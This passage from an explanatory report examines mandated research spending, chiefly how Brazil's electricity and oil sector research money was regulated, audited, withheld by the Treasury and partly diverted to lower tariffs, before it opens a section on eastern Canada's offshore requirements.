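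By 2021 companies had been running efficiency projects under the law for two decades. That year the ministry said it was preparing three studies: an evaluation of the efficiency programme, a method for measuring its effect on the market, and an analysis of incentives for distributors. The auditors accepted these plans and dropped a proposal to order a study of how to divide the money.

### Innovation rules since 2023

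ANEEL responded to the criticisms of the research programme with new rules, which took effect in October 2023. It still checks a finished project's accounts and whether the spending matches the work described, but it no longer scores the project on merit. It now assesses all of a company's projects together over five-year periods, the first of which runs to the end of 2028.

Companies report each year on economic, academic, technological, social and environmental results, including any that appear after a project ends. They can choose subjects outside ANEEL's priorities if the results are at least as good as those expected from priority subjects. They can also hire start-ups in which neither they nor their employees own a stake.

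ANEEL combines the results into two measures. The first, AMPERE, is a weighted sum of the indicators. ANEEL sets the weights, which add up to 1. The method works properly only if the indicators are independent of one another, a condition stated in the rules. Independence will be hard to achieve because a project that supports a doctoral student is likely to produce both a degree and several papers.

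The second measure, AMPARA, ranks companies of similar revenue in the same line of business. ANEEL first puts the indicators on a common scale and applies the weights. It then imagines two companies, one with the best result in the group on every indicator and the other with the worst. A real company's score depends on its distance from each:

score = distance from worst ÷ (distance from best + distance from worst)

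A company three units from the worst and one from the best scores 0.75. The ranking can put pressure on weak performers, but a company could come first even if no one in its group had produced much of value.

The first measure has financial consequences. If a company misses its targets, it may have to put part of what it has spent back into its research account and spend it again. If it exceeds them, ANEEL may let it keep more of the income from its inventions. This gives companies a stronger reason to care about results, but it could also discourage risky research. Judging the projects together reduces that danger, since one success can make up for several failures. But if companies can meet the targets with routine papers or registrations, they will have little reason to attempt anything harder.

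Joint projects could also inflate the totals. The rules divide financial results among the partners in proportion to their spending, but credit non-financial results equally to all of them. If five companies each report the same patent in full, anyone who adds up their reports will count it five times.

The rules also require an independent body to study the programme's impact, using statistical methods where possible, although companies can still pay for evaluations out of their research money. The first annual reports on results were due in March 2025 and the second in March 2026. ANEEL will decide how much of the spending to recognise only after it receives the last of the five-year results, due by 31 March 2029.

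## How Brazil's government diverted energy research money

Between 2011 and 2019, Brazil's electricity companies paid roughly R$6.5 billion to the national science fund and the energy ministry under the research law. No more than about R$250 million of it reached electricity research. The Treasury held back much of the rest to improve the government's finances, and the science fund spent a large part on other programmes. In 2020 the government also claimed some of the research money that companies manage themselves, and used it to hold down electricity prices during the pandemic.

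### How a contingency reserve works

Budgets usually include a contingency reserve for unforeseen expenses, such as flood damage. Brazilian governments have also used the reserve to hold money that the law earmarked for something else. When a company pays its research charge, the Treasury records the payment as revenue. The annual budget then lists the money as a contingency reserve instead of assigning it to research. Unless the government later moves it to another budget line, no agency can spend it, and it remains in the Treasury at the end of the year.

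This helps the government meet its target for the primary balance, which is revenue minus spending, excluding interest on the public debt. If the government collects R$100 million for research and spends R$3 million, the balance improves by R$97 million, as if the government had raised a general tax. Auditors at the TCU described the resulting surplus as money for interest and repayments on the debt.

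The government can also budget money for research and then freeze it during the year. In 2017 the science fund collected more than R$4 billion, but its budget was about R$2.6 billion and the government released R$900 million. Unspent money did not return to the fund the following year. A 2016 constitutional amendment also capped federal spending. Earmarked revenue did not raise the cap, so spending more on research could mean spending less on something else.

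### Where the electricity money went

The TCU found that the energy ministry spent 2.3% of its share on electricity research from 2011 to 2019, or R$55 million out of R$2.45 billion. Almost all of that spending took place in 2011 and 2012. From 2013 to 2019, the ministry spent about R$4 million out of R$1.59 billion, or 0.3%.

The ministry's receipts for 2011 and 2012 may include money that was never meant for research. They exceeded R$425 million each year, about twice the amount expected from the companies' declared obligations. Congress had amended the research law to add a temporary charge of 0.30% of distributors' revenue, payable to the Treasury until the end of 2012. The charge was meant to compensate states for lost fuel-tax revenue. After it expired, the ministry's receipts dropped to R$243 million in 2013. Even without the apparent excess, the ministry would have spent less than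 3% of its share on electricity research.

CT-Energ, the electricity account within the science fund, received more money than the ministry did. The TCU reported that 2.8% of this money went to electricity research, but the rows of its table do not add up to the printed totals. The yearly figures add up to R$194.6 million for research, or 4.8% of the money.

| Use of CT-Energ money, 2011–2019 | Printed total | Sum of the yearly figures | Share of that sum |
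|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity research | 108.0 | 194.6 | 4.8% |
| Treasury surplus | 1,532.8 | 1,671.9 | 41.3% |
| Other science-fund programmes | 2,183.8 | 2,183.7 | 53.9% |
| Total | 3,824.6 | 4,050.2 | 100% |

*R$ million. Sums and shares calculated from the TCU's yearly figures.*

The printed research total nearly equals the sum of the yearly figures without 2018. CT-Energ's recorded spending on electricity research that year was R$86.7 million, more than twice the figure for any other year. The auditors may have missed 2018 when they added up the column, or the 2018 figure may be wrong. The TCU's percentages for the other two uses, 35.9% for the surplus and 61.3% for other programmes, do not match either set of totals. If the yearly figures are right, just under 4% of the two public shares went to electricity research, slightly more than the "less than 3%" in the TCU's decision.

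More than half of CT-Energ's money went to other science-fund programmes. Separate laws allowed this, one for research infrastructure and another for cross-sector programmes. Some of the spending may have helped electricity research indirectly, for example by equipping university laboratories. But electricity customers had paid for it through their tariffs, and under the research law the money was meant for work on electricity.

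The diversion also affected the energy planning that the ministry's share was supposed to fund. A state company, EPE, produces Brazil's ten-year energy plan and its annual energy balance. It never received the research charge directly, because the money went into the Treasury's single account. EPE requested about R$121 million for 2021, but the government's draft budget gave it R$37.4 million, and EPE warned that it might be unable to do work the law required of it. In 2019 the Treasury had collected roughly twice the amount EPE requested in research charges for the ministry.

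### The loss of CT-Petro's royalties

CT-Petro, the science fund's oil account, drew its money from royalties, which oil companies pay the state for extracting its oil. The 1997 petroleum law generally set the royalty at 10% of the value of production and gave the science ministry a quarter of the portion above 5%, for research related to the oil industry. On a field paying the full 10%, the ministry's share was 1.25% of the value of production. This funding was separate from the research clause in the oil contracts, under which companies arrange the spending themselves.

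An oil company owes the same royalty however the government spends it, so Congress could redirect CT-Petro's money without changing the company's costs. In December 2010 it did so for the pre-salt, the large offshore reservoirs beneath a thick layer of salt. It sent the federal administration's royalties from pre-salt concessions to a new Social Fund and barred the ministries that had shared them from receiving any. The Social Fund may support science, but also education, health, culture and poverty relief, and the law guaranteed none of it to oil research. As Brazil's production moved to the pre-salt, CT-Petro's old source of income became less important.

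The royalties that CT-Petro still received were subject to the same withholding as CT-Energ's money. According to the TCU's 2017 figures, the government released less than a quarter of what the science fund collected. Those figures combine both accounts with those of other sectors and do not list CT-Petro separately. The loss of the pre-salt royalties was harder to reverse than the withholding, because a later government could release more of CT-Petro's income in the next budget but would need a new law to recover those royalties.

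### Why the TCU treated the withholding as lawful

The TCU's auditors wrote that failing to spend the money as the research law required seemed illegal at first sight. They decided against that conclusion because governments had also withheld money from many earmarked funds outside electricity research, relying on a clause of the Fiscal Responsibility Law that lets them limit spending when they risk missing their fiscal targets.

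The TCU had already accepted the practice in other cases. In 2017 it examined a fund that had collected R$85.4 billion from telecommunications companies since 1997, mainly to pay for inspecting their services. Less than 5% had gone to inspection, and the Treasury had used about 81% for other purposes, including pensions. The auditors found a legal basis for every use they could identify. They proposed limiting future transfers to the Treasury, but the judge in charge refused because that would have let the telecommunications regulator make the final decision on part of the federal budget. In 2019 another judge rejected a proposed change to the science fund's legal status that would have stopped the government from using its money elsewhere. She cited the fiscal crisis and the government's discretion over public finances.

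The 2021 decision on electricity research followed these precedents. Jorge Oliveira, the judge who wrote the lead opinion, said ordering literal compliance with the research law would be a "simplistic solution" given the state of public finances. The court sent its findings to Congress and ordered a wider audit of the sector funds. It left the decision about the research money to the legislators who approve the annual budget and the officials who carry it out.

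The TCU had not always taken this view. In 2016 it warned the government that using a special fund's money for anything other than the fund's purpose broke both the public finance law of 1964 and the Fiscal Responsibility Law. According to SNEE, the energy ministry's electricity secretariat, the TCU also held in 2019 that the constitution did not allow electricity tariffs to finance policies unrelated to the electricity sector. That ruling concerned subsidies, but the same objection applies to research charges used to repay the national debt. The auditors of the research programme made the same point, writing that the diversion turned a sector charge into a kind of tax.

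In 2021, Brazil's hydroelectric reservoirs were short of water because of a drought. Oliveira also suggested that the country's energy situation might have been less worrying if the government had spent the money as the law intended. That is possible, but research can take many years to affect electricity supply, and the audit did not identify any project that would have helped.

### The 2021 law against withholding

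Congress was already trying to protect the science fund. Rivano (2022), in a dissertation on the fund's governance, dates its financial crisis to 2013, when withholding and low spending limits began to leave it short of money, and finds that weak management made the problem worse. Withholding from CT-Energ began earlier. According to the TCU, R$327 million went to the surplus in 2011 and 2012 alone.

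In August 2020, Brazil's Senate approved a bill to end the practice. The vote was 71 to 1, and the lower house later approved the bill by 385 to 18, according to a letter from scientific organisations published by the pharmacology society SBFTE (2021). President Jair Bolsonaro signed it as Complementary Law 177 on 12 January 2021, but vetoed two of its main provisions.

The parts he signed limited the government's power to freeze the fund's spending. The first article, reproduced in Juruá Docs' *Lei Complementar 177, de 12/01/2021* (2021), exempted science and innovation spending from freezes if it came from a fund created for that purpose. The law also changed the fund's legal status. It had been only an accounting fund, a set of entries in the Treasury's books that did not keep its unspent money from one year to the next. It is now "accounting and financial" in nature, according to the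 compiled text of Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 11.540, de 12 de novembro de 2007* (2007).

One veto removed the ban on placing the fund's money in a contingency reserve. Without that ban, the exemption from freezes would have protected little, because the government could still have kept the money out of the research budget. The other veto removed a clause releasing money already in the 2020 reserve. The news outlet Brasil de Fato put the amounts at about R$4.8 billion for 2021 and R$4.2 billion for 2020, and reported that more than 90 scientific and academic organisations were campaigning against the vetoes. In March 2021 Congress overrode the first veto, which restored the ban.

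The government tried again in August 2022 with Provisional Measure 1,136. A provisional measure has the force of law as soon as the president issues it, but it lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. This measure limited the fund's spending to 58% of its expected revenue in 2023, rising by ten percentage points a year to 88% in 2026, and allowed full spending only from 2027. Congress did not approve it, so it lapsed in February 2023 and the ban on reserves applied again.

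Even so, the 2021 law only partly protects electricity research. It prevents the Treasury from withholding the science fund's money, but the fund could still spend CT-Energ's income on other programmes, as it did with more than half of that income in 2011–2019. The energy ministry's share has even less protection, because it goes to the Treasury rather than to a research fund. The law also does not cover CT-Petro's lost royalties, because it applies only to money that the science fund is entitled to receive.

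A 2022 veto showed that the government still counted on the electricity money. Congress had passed a clause to keep the distributors' 1% obligation split equally between research and efficiency, but the president vetoed it in Law 14,514. He argued in the veto message, quoted in the industry magazine O Setor Elétrico (2023), that the clause would postpone federal revenue and make fiscal targets harder to reach. With the veto, the efficiency rate fell from 0.50% to 0.25%, and the research rate rose to 0.75%.

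The veto increased the research obligation on paper, but for a reason that had little to do with research. Distributors owed the same total, but the government received more of it, because 60 per cent of research money goes to the science fund and the ministry, whereas distributors spend most of the efficiency money themselves. A distributor with net operating revenue of R$10 billion would pay the two public bodies R$30 million at a research rate of 0.50% and R$45 million at 0.75%.

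### How the pandemic opened the companies' research money

The Treasury could not withhold the companies' own share, because they never paid it to the government. In an article published on 23 July 2020, the day before the research law's twentieth anniversary, Castro and two colleagues from the electricity research group GESEL praised the programme for not depending on the public budget. They also feared that the government would use the programme's money to cover losses from the pandemic.

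Electricity demand had fallen that spring, which left distributors short of cash. The government authorised loans to them, which customers would repay through the CDE (Conta de Desenvolvimento Energético), an account that finances subsidies such as discounts for low-income households. Most of the account's money comes from a charge on electricity customers, so money from another source can reduce that charge. On 16 April 2020, ANEEL staff suggested paying part of the companies' research and efficiency money into the account.

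The government adopted the idea in Provisional Measure 998 of 1 September 2020, which Congress converted into Law 14,120 on 1 March 2021. The enacted text, gov.br's *Lei nº 14.120/2021* (2021), amended the research law to make lower tariffs an aim of the money paid into the CDE. ANEEL issued the detailed rules, Resolution 929, on 30 March.

The TCU's summary of the law wrongly says that at least 70% of uncommitted money had to go to the CDE. The text published by the Câmara dos Deputados reserves at least 70% of the available total for research and efficiency projects, including contributions to the research centre CEPEL. At most 30% of the money from new obligations could therefore go to price relief, and only if companies had not committed it to projects they had contracted or started.

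The 70% minimum applies only to new money. A separate paragraph covers old balances and rejected projects:

| Source of the money | What could go to the CDE | End date in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations from 1 September 2020 | Uncommitted money, up to 30% of the total available | 31 December 2025 |
| Older balances uncommitted on 1 September 2020 | The full amount | None |
| Projects that ANEEL rejected or companies could not prove they had carried out | The full amount | None |

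The distributor in the earlier example, with revenue of R$10 billion and equal rates for research and efficiency, managed R$20 million of research money and R$40 million of efficiency money each year. The law allowed at most R$18 million of that R$60 million to go to the CDE, even if the company had no projects. But if the company had also entered September 2020 with R$50 million in uncommitted balances, it could lose the full R$50 million.

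### How much money moved

ANEEL calculated that companies owed the CDE R$1.75 billion from their old balances, to be paid monthly from April to December 2021. It estimated that new obligations would provide another R$2.14 billion by the end of 2025, including R$480 million in 2021. For the new money, it set each company's percentage according to how much the company had already committed to projects.

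The R$3.89 billion total was planned before the first payment. The amount companies eventually paid may differ, partly because the estimate for new money depended on nearly five years of future revenue. A budget note from ANEEL (2025) lists the transfers among the changes that affected the CDE's budget from 2021 onwards, but does not give the final amount transferred.

Both amounts combine research and efficiency money, so the loss to research was smaller than the total. The R$1.75 billion is close to the TCU's figure of R$1.7 billion only by coincidence. ANEEL counted money from both programmes that had no project at the end of August 2020, while the TCU counted only research money that companies had held for too long at the end of 2019. Companies had R$3.1 billion in their research accounts at that point, so they must have spent or committed a good part of it by the end of the following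 August.

### The case for and against the price relief

The argument for the relief was that customers had already paid for research that companies had not carried out. Unlike the Treasury's withholding, using the unspent money to lower tariffs returned it to customers. It also cleared balances that ANEEL's penalties had failed to reduce.

However, the refund did not necessarily go to the people who had paid. The CDE collects its charge from customers across the country, so they all shared the benefit. Customers of a distributor that had neglected its research got back only part of what that distributor paid in, and the rest went to customers of other distributors, including those that had met their obligations.

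The relief was also small. Castro and colleagues estimated it at 0.4% of tariffs, or about 80 centavos on a monthly bill of R$200, and argued that the harm to innovation would be much greater. Their estimate predates the provisional measure, so it does not reflect the final rules, which protected most of the new money. They also had an interest in the outcome, since GESEL received funding from the programme. But ANEEL's figures also suggest that the continuing benefit was modest. New obligations were expected to provide about R$400 million a year, less than 1% of the provisional 2026 CDE budget of R$52.7 billion reported by SNEE.

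It is harder to judge how much research the country lost. If companies had left the old balances idle for another decade, taking the money away would have prevented little research. But they had begun to reduce those balances in 2018 and 2019, and they were also taking on larger projects. Castro and colleagues report that ANEEL's 2018 call on electric mobility led to 32 projects with about 1,100 researchers and planned spending of nearly R$500 million over four years, more than R$80 million of it from companies outside the electricity sector. The law exempted projects already under contract, but it diverted money that could have paid for later ones.

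The government did not study these effects beforehand, as Oliveira noted in the TCU's lead opinion. The auditors also found that the data used to justify the change were imprecise. The change probably affected which projects companies chose, because they could keep money from going to the CDE by contracting or starting a project. This gave them a reason to spend sooner, but also to approve weak proposals.

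### What ended in December 2025

The transfer of uncommitted money from new obligations ended on 31 December 2025, the date set in the law. Amendments up to November 2025 did not extend it.

The rest of the diversion has no end date. Companies still owe the CDE any uncommitted balance from before September 2020, as well as money from projects that ANEEL rejects or that they cannot prove they carried out. This gives a cautious company a reason to hold on to new money, which stays in its research account and earns interest for future projects. If the company spends that money on a project that ANEEL later rejects, it must pay the same amount again into the CDE.

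## The research clause in Brazil's oil and gas contracts

Oil and gas companies in Brazil owed R$4.2 billion in research spending for 2024 under a clause in their production contracts. They spend this money themselves, at universities, with Brazilian suppliers or in their own laboratories. It never enters the Treasury, so the government cannot withhold it the way it withheld money from the electricity charge and the royalties of CT-Petro. The clause is weaker on supervision, which is the responsibility of ANP, the federal oil regulator.

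### A condition of access to the oil

The 1997 petroleum law gave ANP the task of encouraging research and new technology, but it set no percentage. The contracts set it, as part of a secondary duty that a company accepts along with the right to produce. ANP reads the law as letting it regulate this research but not pay for research directly. In 2021 the CNPE, the council that advises the president on energy policy, told both ANP and ANEEL which research subjects to favour.

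The oil companies' research obligation is set by contract, which makes it harder to change than the electricity companies' obligation, which is set by statute. Congress changed the research rate for every electricity company by amending a law. The oil industry's institute, IBP, argues in *A cláusula de PD&I na indústria de petróleo e gás natural* (2024) that Congress cannot do the same for oil. Companies won their fields at auction on stated terms, and Brazilian law protects concluded agreements, so IBP holds that a new law could redirect the research money only under future contracts that provide for it. IBP represents companies that want to keep control of the money, and a court might disagree. In practice, though, contracts from different years do have different rules on who receives the money, and ANP applies them side by side.

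The rate and the base depend on the kind of contract. Under a concession, the company owns the oil it extracts and pays the state royalties. It also pays a levy called the special participation on fields with very large output or high profits, and only on these fields must it spend 1% of gross revenue on research. Under a production-sharing contract, which Brazil introduced in 2010 for the pre-salt, the state takes part of the oil itself, and the 1% rate applies to every field in the contract area. The rate is 0.5% under the transfer of rights, a single 2010 agreement in which the government sold Petrobras, the oil company it controls, the right to produce up to five billion barrels in the pre-salt.

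Take a field that produces 100,000 barrels a day and sells them at R$400 each. Its gross revenue for the year is:

100,000 × 365 × R$400 = R$14.6 billion

The company must spend R$146 million on research at the 1% rate. It would owe R$73 million under the transfer of rights, and nothing under a concession if the field did not pay the special participation.

This exemption spares old and marginal fields, where 1% of revenue could take up much of a small profit. It also makes the obligation jump when a concession field begins to pay the special participation, because the field then owes 1% of all its revenue, not just of the revenue above some limit.

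### Who must receive the money

The contracts name three kinds of recipient: research institutions (including universities), Brazilian companies such as equipment suppliers, and the oil companies themselves. The split among them depends on the bidding round in which the government awarded the contract. Round Zero, in 1998, confirmed Petrobras's rights to fields it was already working, without an auction.

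| Contract | Research institutions | Brazilian companies | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, rounds 0–10 | At least 50% | No minimum | Up to 50% |
| Concessions, rounds 11–13, and the first production-sharing round | At least 50% | At least 10% | Up to 40% |
| Concessions from round 14, and production sharing from the second round | 30–40% | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| Transfer of rights | 100% | None | None |

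*Required division of the research money, by contract.*

An oil company can spend at most the share in the last column on its own research. For the field in the example, that is R$73 million under the oldest concessions and R$58.4 million under the newest.

The rules that began with round 14 moved guaranteed money from universities to suppliers. On the same field, the minimum for research institutions fell from R$73 million to R$43.8 million, and the minimum for Brazilian companies rose to R$43.8 million, from zero in the first rounds. Universities can still receive more from the flexible share, but they have to persuade the oil company to choose them. Under the transfer of rights, the rate is only 0.5%, but all the money is reserved for research institutions, so they receive R$73 million, the same as the guaranteed half of a 1% obligation.

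### Accreditation and eligible work

ANP must accredit a university or institute before it can receive the share reserved for research institutions. Using ANP data from 2022, the IBP counted more than 170 accredited institutions with a combined total of more than 1,000 research units. Accreditation does not show whether a particular project is worth doing.

The projects that companies submit give a good idea of what counts. Moura (2025), in *Cláusula que transforma*, a presentation for ANP's technology and environment department, sorts the 758 projects submitted in 2024 by type:

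| Type of project | Projects in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied research | 421 |
| Experimental development | 117 |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 81 |
| Infrastructure | 70 |
| Basic research | 37 |
| Environmental research | 16 |
| Research in information and communication technology | 9 |
| Other | 7 |

Infrastructure is a separate category, so a company can meet part of its obligation by building or equipping a laboratory. ANEEL's current rules for electricity companies, by contrast, exclude projects that consist only of buying equipment. A university laboratory can serve many projects and companies for decades, which is a good argument for the oil rule, but buying equipment does not guarantee that anyone will use it for research.

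Only 5% of the projects were basic research. More than half were applied research, and another quarter were development work, prototypes or pilot plants. Morgan and Tierney's reason for expecting little displacement of existing research therefore does not apply here. There may still be some projects that no company would have paid for voluntarily, but the type of project alone is not enough to establish that.

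### How much money the clause generates

Obligations nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, by the figures in Moura's presentation:

| Year | Obligation (R$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 4.2 |

These sums total R$24.2 billion over the ten years. In 2019 oil companies owed almost three times as much as electricity companies could spend on their own projects.

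The IBP says more than R$29 billion has been invested since 1998, but the accompanying chart shows that this figure is for obligations up to September 2023. Adding a quarter of the 2023 obligation and all of the 2024 obligation brings total obligations to about R$34 billion by the end of 2024, without adjusting for inflation. About 70% of that arose in the last ten years.

Because the obligation is a percentage of gross revenue, it rises and falls with output, the world oil price and the exchange rate. It almost tripled between 2020 and 2022, then fell by 11% in a year. A university that hires staff in a good year can't count on the same money in the next. Long projects reduce the effect of these swings. The projects submitted in 2024 had planned spending of R$13.98 billion, more than three times that year's obligation, so companies presumably expect to spread the cost over several years.

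All the annual figures record what companies owed. They do not show how much of the spending ANP has examined and accepted.

### Petrobras and its research centre

Petrobras is by far the largest company subject to the clause. The IBP charts Petrobras's obligations against the combined total for all other operators. Petrobras was the only company in Round Zero and the only one to sign the transfer-of-rights contract.

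Petrobras also had a strong research organisation before the clause existed. Its research centre, Cenpes, is on the campus of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, a long-standing partner. In 1986, twelve years before the first concession contracts, Petrobras began a programme to develop technology for deep water, where its largest discoveries lay. Such a company would have done a good deal of research without the clause, so it is hard to judge how much research the clause added.

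The share reserved for research institutions probably matters more to Petrobras than the 1% rate. Suppose Petrobras owes R$146 million on a Round Zero field and, without the clause, would have spent R$100 million on eligible work at Cenpes and nothing at universities. It can count R$73 million of the Cenpes work toward the obligation and must spend the other R$73 million at research institutions. If it keeps the Cenpes budget at R$100 million, total research rises by R$73 million. If it cuts that budget to R$73 million, total research rises by R$46 million and Cenpes loses R$27 million.

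With no reserved share, Petrobras could have met the same obligation by spending another R$46 million at Cenpes. The effect on total research would have been similar, but universities would have received nothing. In this example, the clause changes where research takes place more than how much is done. The real figures may differ a great deal, since Petrobras would surely have paid for some university research without the clause.

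### What the auditors found

ANP's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of the clause in 2016 and again in a study completed in 2023. Both times they judged the checks unsatisfactory and asked for objective criteria and performance indicators to measure results. In the second review, they found that ANP had not carried out the recommendations of the first and that the problem had grown worse. ANP had no adequate computer system for the programme, so it lacked the information needed to build indicators.

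A company reports its expenses after the work, and ANP examines them in detail. According to a survey of companies and researchers summarized in ANP (2025), there are too few staff to go through the large numbers of expenses one by one, so unexamined accounts pile up. Respondents also said that information is scattered and much of the work is manual, so the same question may need a fresh interpretation each time it arises. ANEEL's reviews of electricity projects were also slow, but they scored each project on its merits.

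The TCU also audited research programmes in oil, gas and mining. According to ANP, the audit found that the oil programme began without a strategy. Nobody had set medium- and long-term objectives, explained how the spending would achieve them, or drawn up plans with targets and indicators. Companies could therefore comply fully for twenty years while nobody could tell whether the policy had succeeded.

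The TCU also concluded that ANP's supervision discouraged real innovation, an effect it called a reverse incentive. This is probably because ambitious projects change course as researchers learn, and may need unexpected purchases that are harder to justify to an accountant years later than the tidy records of a predictable project. If ANP looks closely at expenses and hardly at all at results, a company takes a risk by choosing an ambitious project and gains nothing with the regulator if it succeeds. The survey answers support this explanation, since respondents complained that they could not predict when ANP would finish its analysis, but they don't show how many companies chose safer projects as a result.

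### Why suppliers received little

According to the TCU, Brazilian suppliers participated little in the projects compared with the other recipients. The auditors read this as a sign that the clause contributed little to two of its declared aims, developing national industry and increasing the Brazilian share of the industry's purchases.

Timing may explain part of the shortfall. Contracts from the first ten rounds have no minimum for Brazilian companies, and a field can take many years to go from auction to production. The newer contracts set a 30% minimum, so the suppliers' share should rise as more fields under those contracts start producing.

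Suppliers also need customers for what they develop. Brazil's local-content rules oblige oil companies to buy a minimum share of goods and services in the country, and a later TCU audit found that the government had not coordinated these rules well with the research clause. The two could complement each other. For example, a supplier could use research money to develop a valve, and an oil company that bought the valve could count the purchase towards its local-content requirement.

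The case for combining them is stronger for subsea systems than for production platforms. Subsea systems, which carry oil and gas from the wells to the platform, averaged 42% Brazilian content, just above the 40% requirement, and Brazilian firms already exported complex components. Floating and fixed production platforms averaged 19%, below the required 25%, and 96% of the value of their hulls came from abroad. The auditors traced the platforms' poor result mainly to foreign shipyards' cheaper finance, higher productivity and lower taxes, advantages that a research grant will not remove.

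Oil companies usually hire an international contractor to deliver the whole platform, and that contractor chooses the suppliers. Abimaq, the Brazilian machinery makers' association, told the auditors that many of its members were never asked to bid, and that designs drawn up abroad used specifications that put Brazilian products at a disadvantage. A supplier could therefore complete a successful research project and still fail to sell the resulting product.

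The auditors suggested giving oil companies credit towards local-content requirements for useful research spending, including work to develop new suppliers. This would give companies a stronger reason to involve suppliers, but also a stronger reason to relabel other spending as research. If ANP let the same spending count towards the research clause too, one project could satisfy both obligations, and ANP would need better checks on the research than it has had so far.

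### The case for the clause

The IBP's defence relies mainly on examples. It lists university laboratories in the North and Northeast (in Salvador, Recife, Natal and Belém), a supercomputer at an industrial research centre in Salvador, and work with the navy's research centre to monitor marine life off the Brazilian coast. It also cites Sirius, a particle accelerator that scientists in many fields use to study materials at the atomic and molecular level.

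These are the most persuasive cases for additionality, because an oil company has little commercial reason to equip a public laboratory that its competitors can use, or to support a particle accelerator for biologists and chemists. But the IBP does not say how much the clause contributed to each project, and a shared facility like Sirius could have had other funders.

Petrobras developed a deep-water system called HISEP to separate carbon dioxide-rich gas at high pressure on the seabed and pump it back into the reservoir. The platform then has less gas to handle, so the field can produce more oil, at a lower cost and with lower emissions per barrel. Petrobras stands to earn a great deal from HISEP if it works as planned, and might have developed it without the clause, so it is weak evidence that the clause was necessary.

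The IBP reports that a professional training programme for the industry taught more than 90,000 people between 2004 and 2015, and that ANP's own programme supported 8,290 people between 1999 and 2015 and another 1,147 between 2020 and October 2021. It puts training spending under the clause at R$215.8 million for 2012–2021. That is less than 2% of the obligations that arose in 2015–2021 alone, so training can account for only a small part of what the clause funded.

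The IBP also presents the clause as a source of money for the move away from fossil fuels. However, 56% of the projects ANP authorised from 2016 onwards concerned oil and gas exploration and production, and only 3% concerned biofuels and 3% other energy sources. The share devoted to digital technology, renewable energy and decarbonisation rose from 13% in 2017 to 28% in 2021. This increase overstates the shift away from fossil fuels because the category includes digital tools, which an oil company can use to produce more oil. Hydrogen, the largest of the low-carbon technologies for which the IBP gives amounts, received R$108.5 million in 2022, about 2.5% of that year's obligation.

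The IBP also gives examples of uses outside the industry. Equipment that removes salt from seawater before it is injected into oil reservoirs can supply drinking water, and mathematical models of reservoirs have helped doctors interpret magnetic resonance scans. The IBP describes these as technologies from the oil industry in general and does not show that money from the clause paid for them.

ANP has measured neither the projects' results nor their wider effects, so its records are a poor basis for an independent study. The examples make it plausible that the clause strengthened Brazilian universities, but they don't show how much of the R$34 billion paid for research that would not have happened otherwise.

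### The revision of ANP's rules

ANP's detailed rules are in Resolution 918 of 2023, which replaced a resolution from 2019. Criticism from the auditors led ANP to put a revision on its regulatory agenda for 2025–2026. The agency wants to judge a company's projects as a portfolio, assess their quality, find gaps in Brazil's technology, and correct problems while the work is under way. ANEEL made a similar change in 2023.

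ANP began with a public survey, which ran from 24 July to 24 September 2025. It wrote to every oil company with a research obligation, to the IBP and the suppliers' association, and to the coordinators of all the accredited research units. It received 257 suggestions from only 29 respondents, 23 of whom answered on behalf of an organisation. Of the 223 suggestions about specific rules, 187 were for changes, 26 for additions and 10 for deletions.

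Most respondents wanted less checking of individual expenses, and they have an interest in this because the expenses are often their own. Their complaints are more credible because ANP's internal auditors and the TCU had reached similar conclusions. Even so, dropping the accounting checks before reliable checks on results exist would be a mistake, because a company could then relabel ordinary work as research with little risk of discovery.

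When ANP's staff signed the survey report in February 2026, they still had to complete the impact analysis, draft a new resolution, and put it to public consultation and a hearing. ANP opened a consultation on its regulatory agenda on 29 October 2026, as reported in Petronotícias' *ANP atualiza regras para cessão de contratos, abre consulta sobre a agenda*. If the revision is not finished by the end of the year, it will have to continue beyond the agenda that started it.

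### A claim on the money by the regulator

ANP itself has been short of money. In July 2025 its acting director-general gave a presentation to the Senate's infrastructure committee, *Impactos da restrição orçamentária nas atividades da ANP* (Caselli, 2025), on how budget limits were affecting the agency's work. Congress was by then considering Bill 399/2025, on the regulation of the oil and fuel industries.

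In February 2026 Brazil's two main scientific societies, the Brazilian Academy of Sciences (ABC) and the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science (SBPC), warned of a possible amendment that would send part of the research money to ANP. In their *Nota de Alerta* (2026), they accept that ANP needs proper funding but argue that it should come from the public budget. The societies were responding to discussions in Congress and did not cite a published amendment or a percentage. For scale, 10% of the 2024 obligation was R$420 million.

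There is a case for spending a little of the money on supervision, because ANP lacks the staff and systems to check how the rest is spent. But money for ANP's general running costs would pay for no research and might not improve the checks. It would also give ANP a financial interest in the clause it supervises. The scientific societies have an interest too, because universities are among the main recipients.

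The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill, and it reached the Senate on 4 May 2026. The official summary in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 399, de 2025* (2025) lists a new fee that the industries ANP regulates would pay for its inspections and services, which would give ANP another source of income. The summary does not mention the research clause, which suggests that the Chamber chose the fee instead, although a summary may not list every provision. As of August 2026, the Senate's leadership had not yet referred the bill for consideration.

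A different bill, 5066/2020, would write the clause's percentages into the petroleum law. The version issued in the name of Senate president Davi Alcolumbre keeps the existing rates but reserves at least half the money for accredited universities and research centres, which would reverse the cut to that share introduced with round 14. But up to 30% of the reserved money could go to business incubators and suppliers, so the institutions would be guaranteed 35% of the total for their own work.

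The bill would also guarantee each of Brazil's five regions at least 10% of the total within five years. If companies paid institutions only the required 50%, each region would have to receive the same amount, regardless of how many researchers it had. Companies would need to find or build research capacity in places where little exists. This could spread expertise more widely, but it could also lead companies to fund weak projects to meet the quota. The bill would let the government phase in the minimums and reduce them where necessary to protect projects already under way.

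Putting the percentages in a statute would stop a future government from leaving the clause out of new contracts. It would also let Congress redirect the money by amending the statute, as it did in 2021 with the electricity companies' research obligation.

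## Research spending requirements for offshore oil in eastern Canada

Oil companies producing off Newfoundland and Labrador must spend a percentage of their revenue on research, education and training in the province. They spent about C$810 million between 2004 and the end of 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of C-NLOER, the joint federal and provincial body that regulates the offshore industry. Unlike Brazil, which wrote its percentage into oil contracts before companies signed them, Newfoundland's regulator set one only after two fields were producing. Canada has since paid ExxonMobil's subsidiary twice because of the change.

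### A duty without an amount

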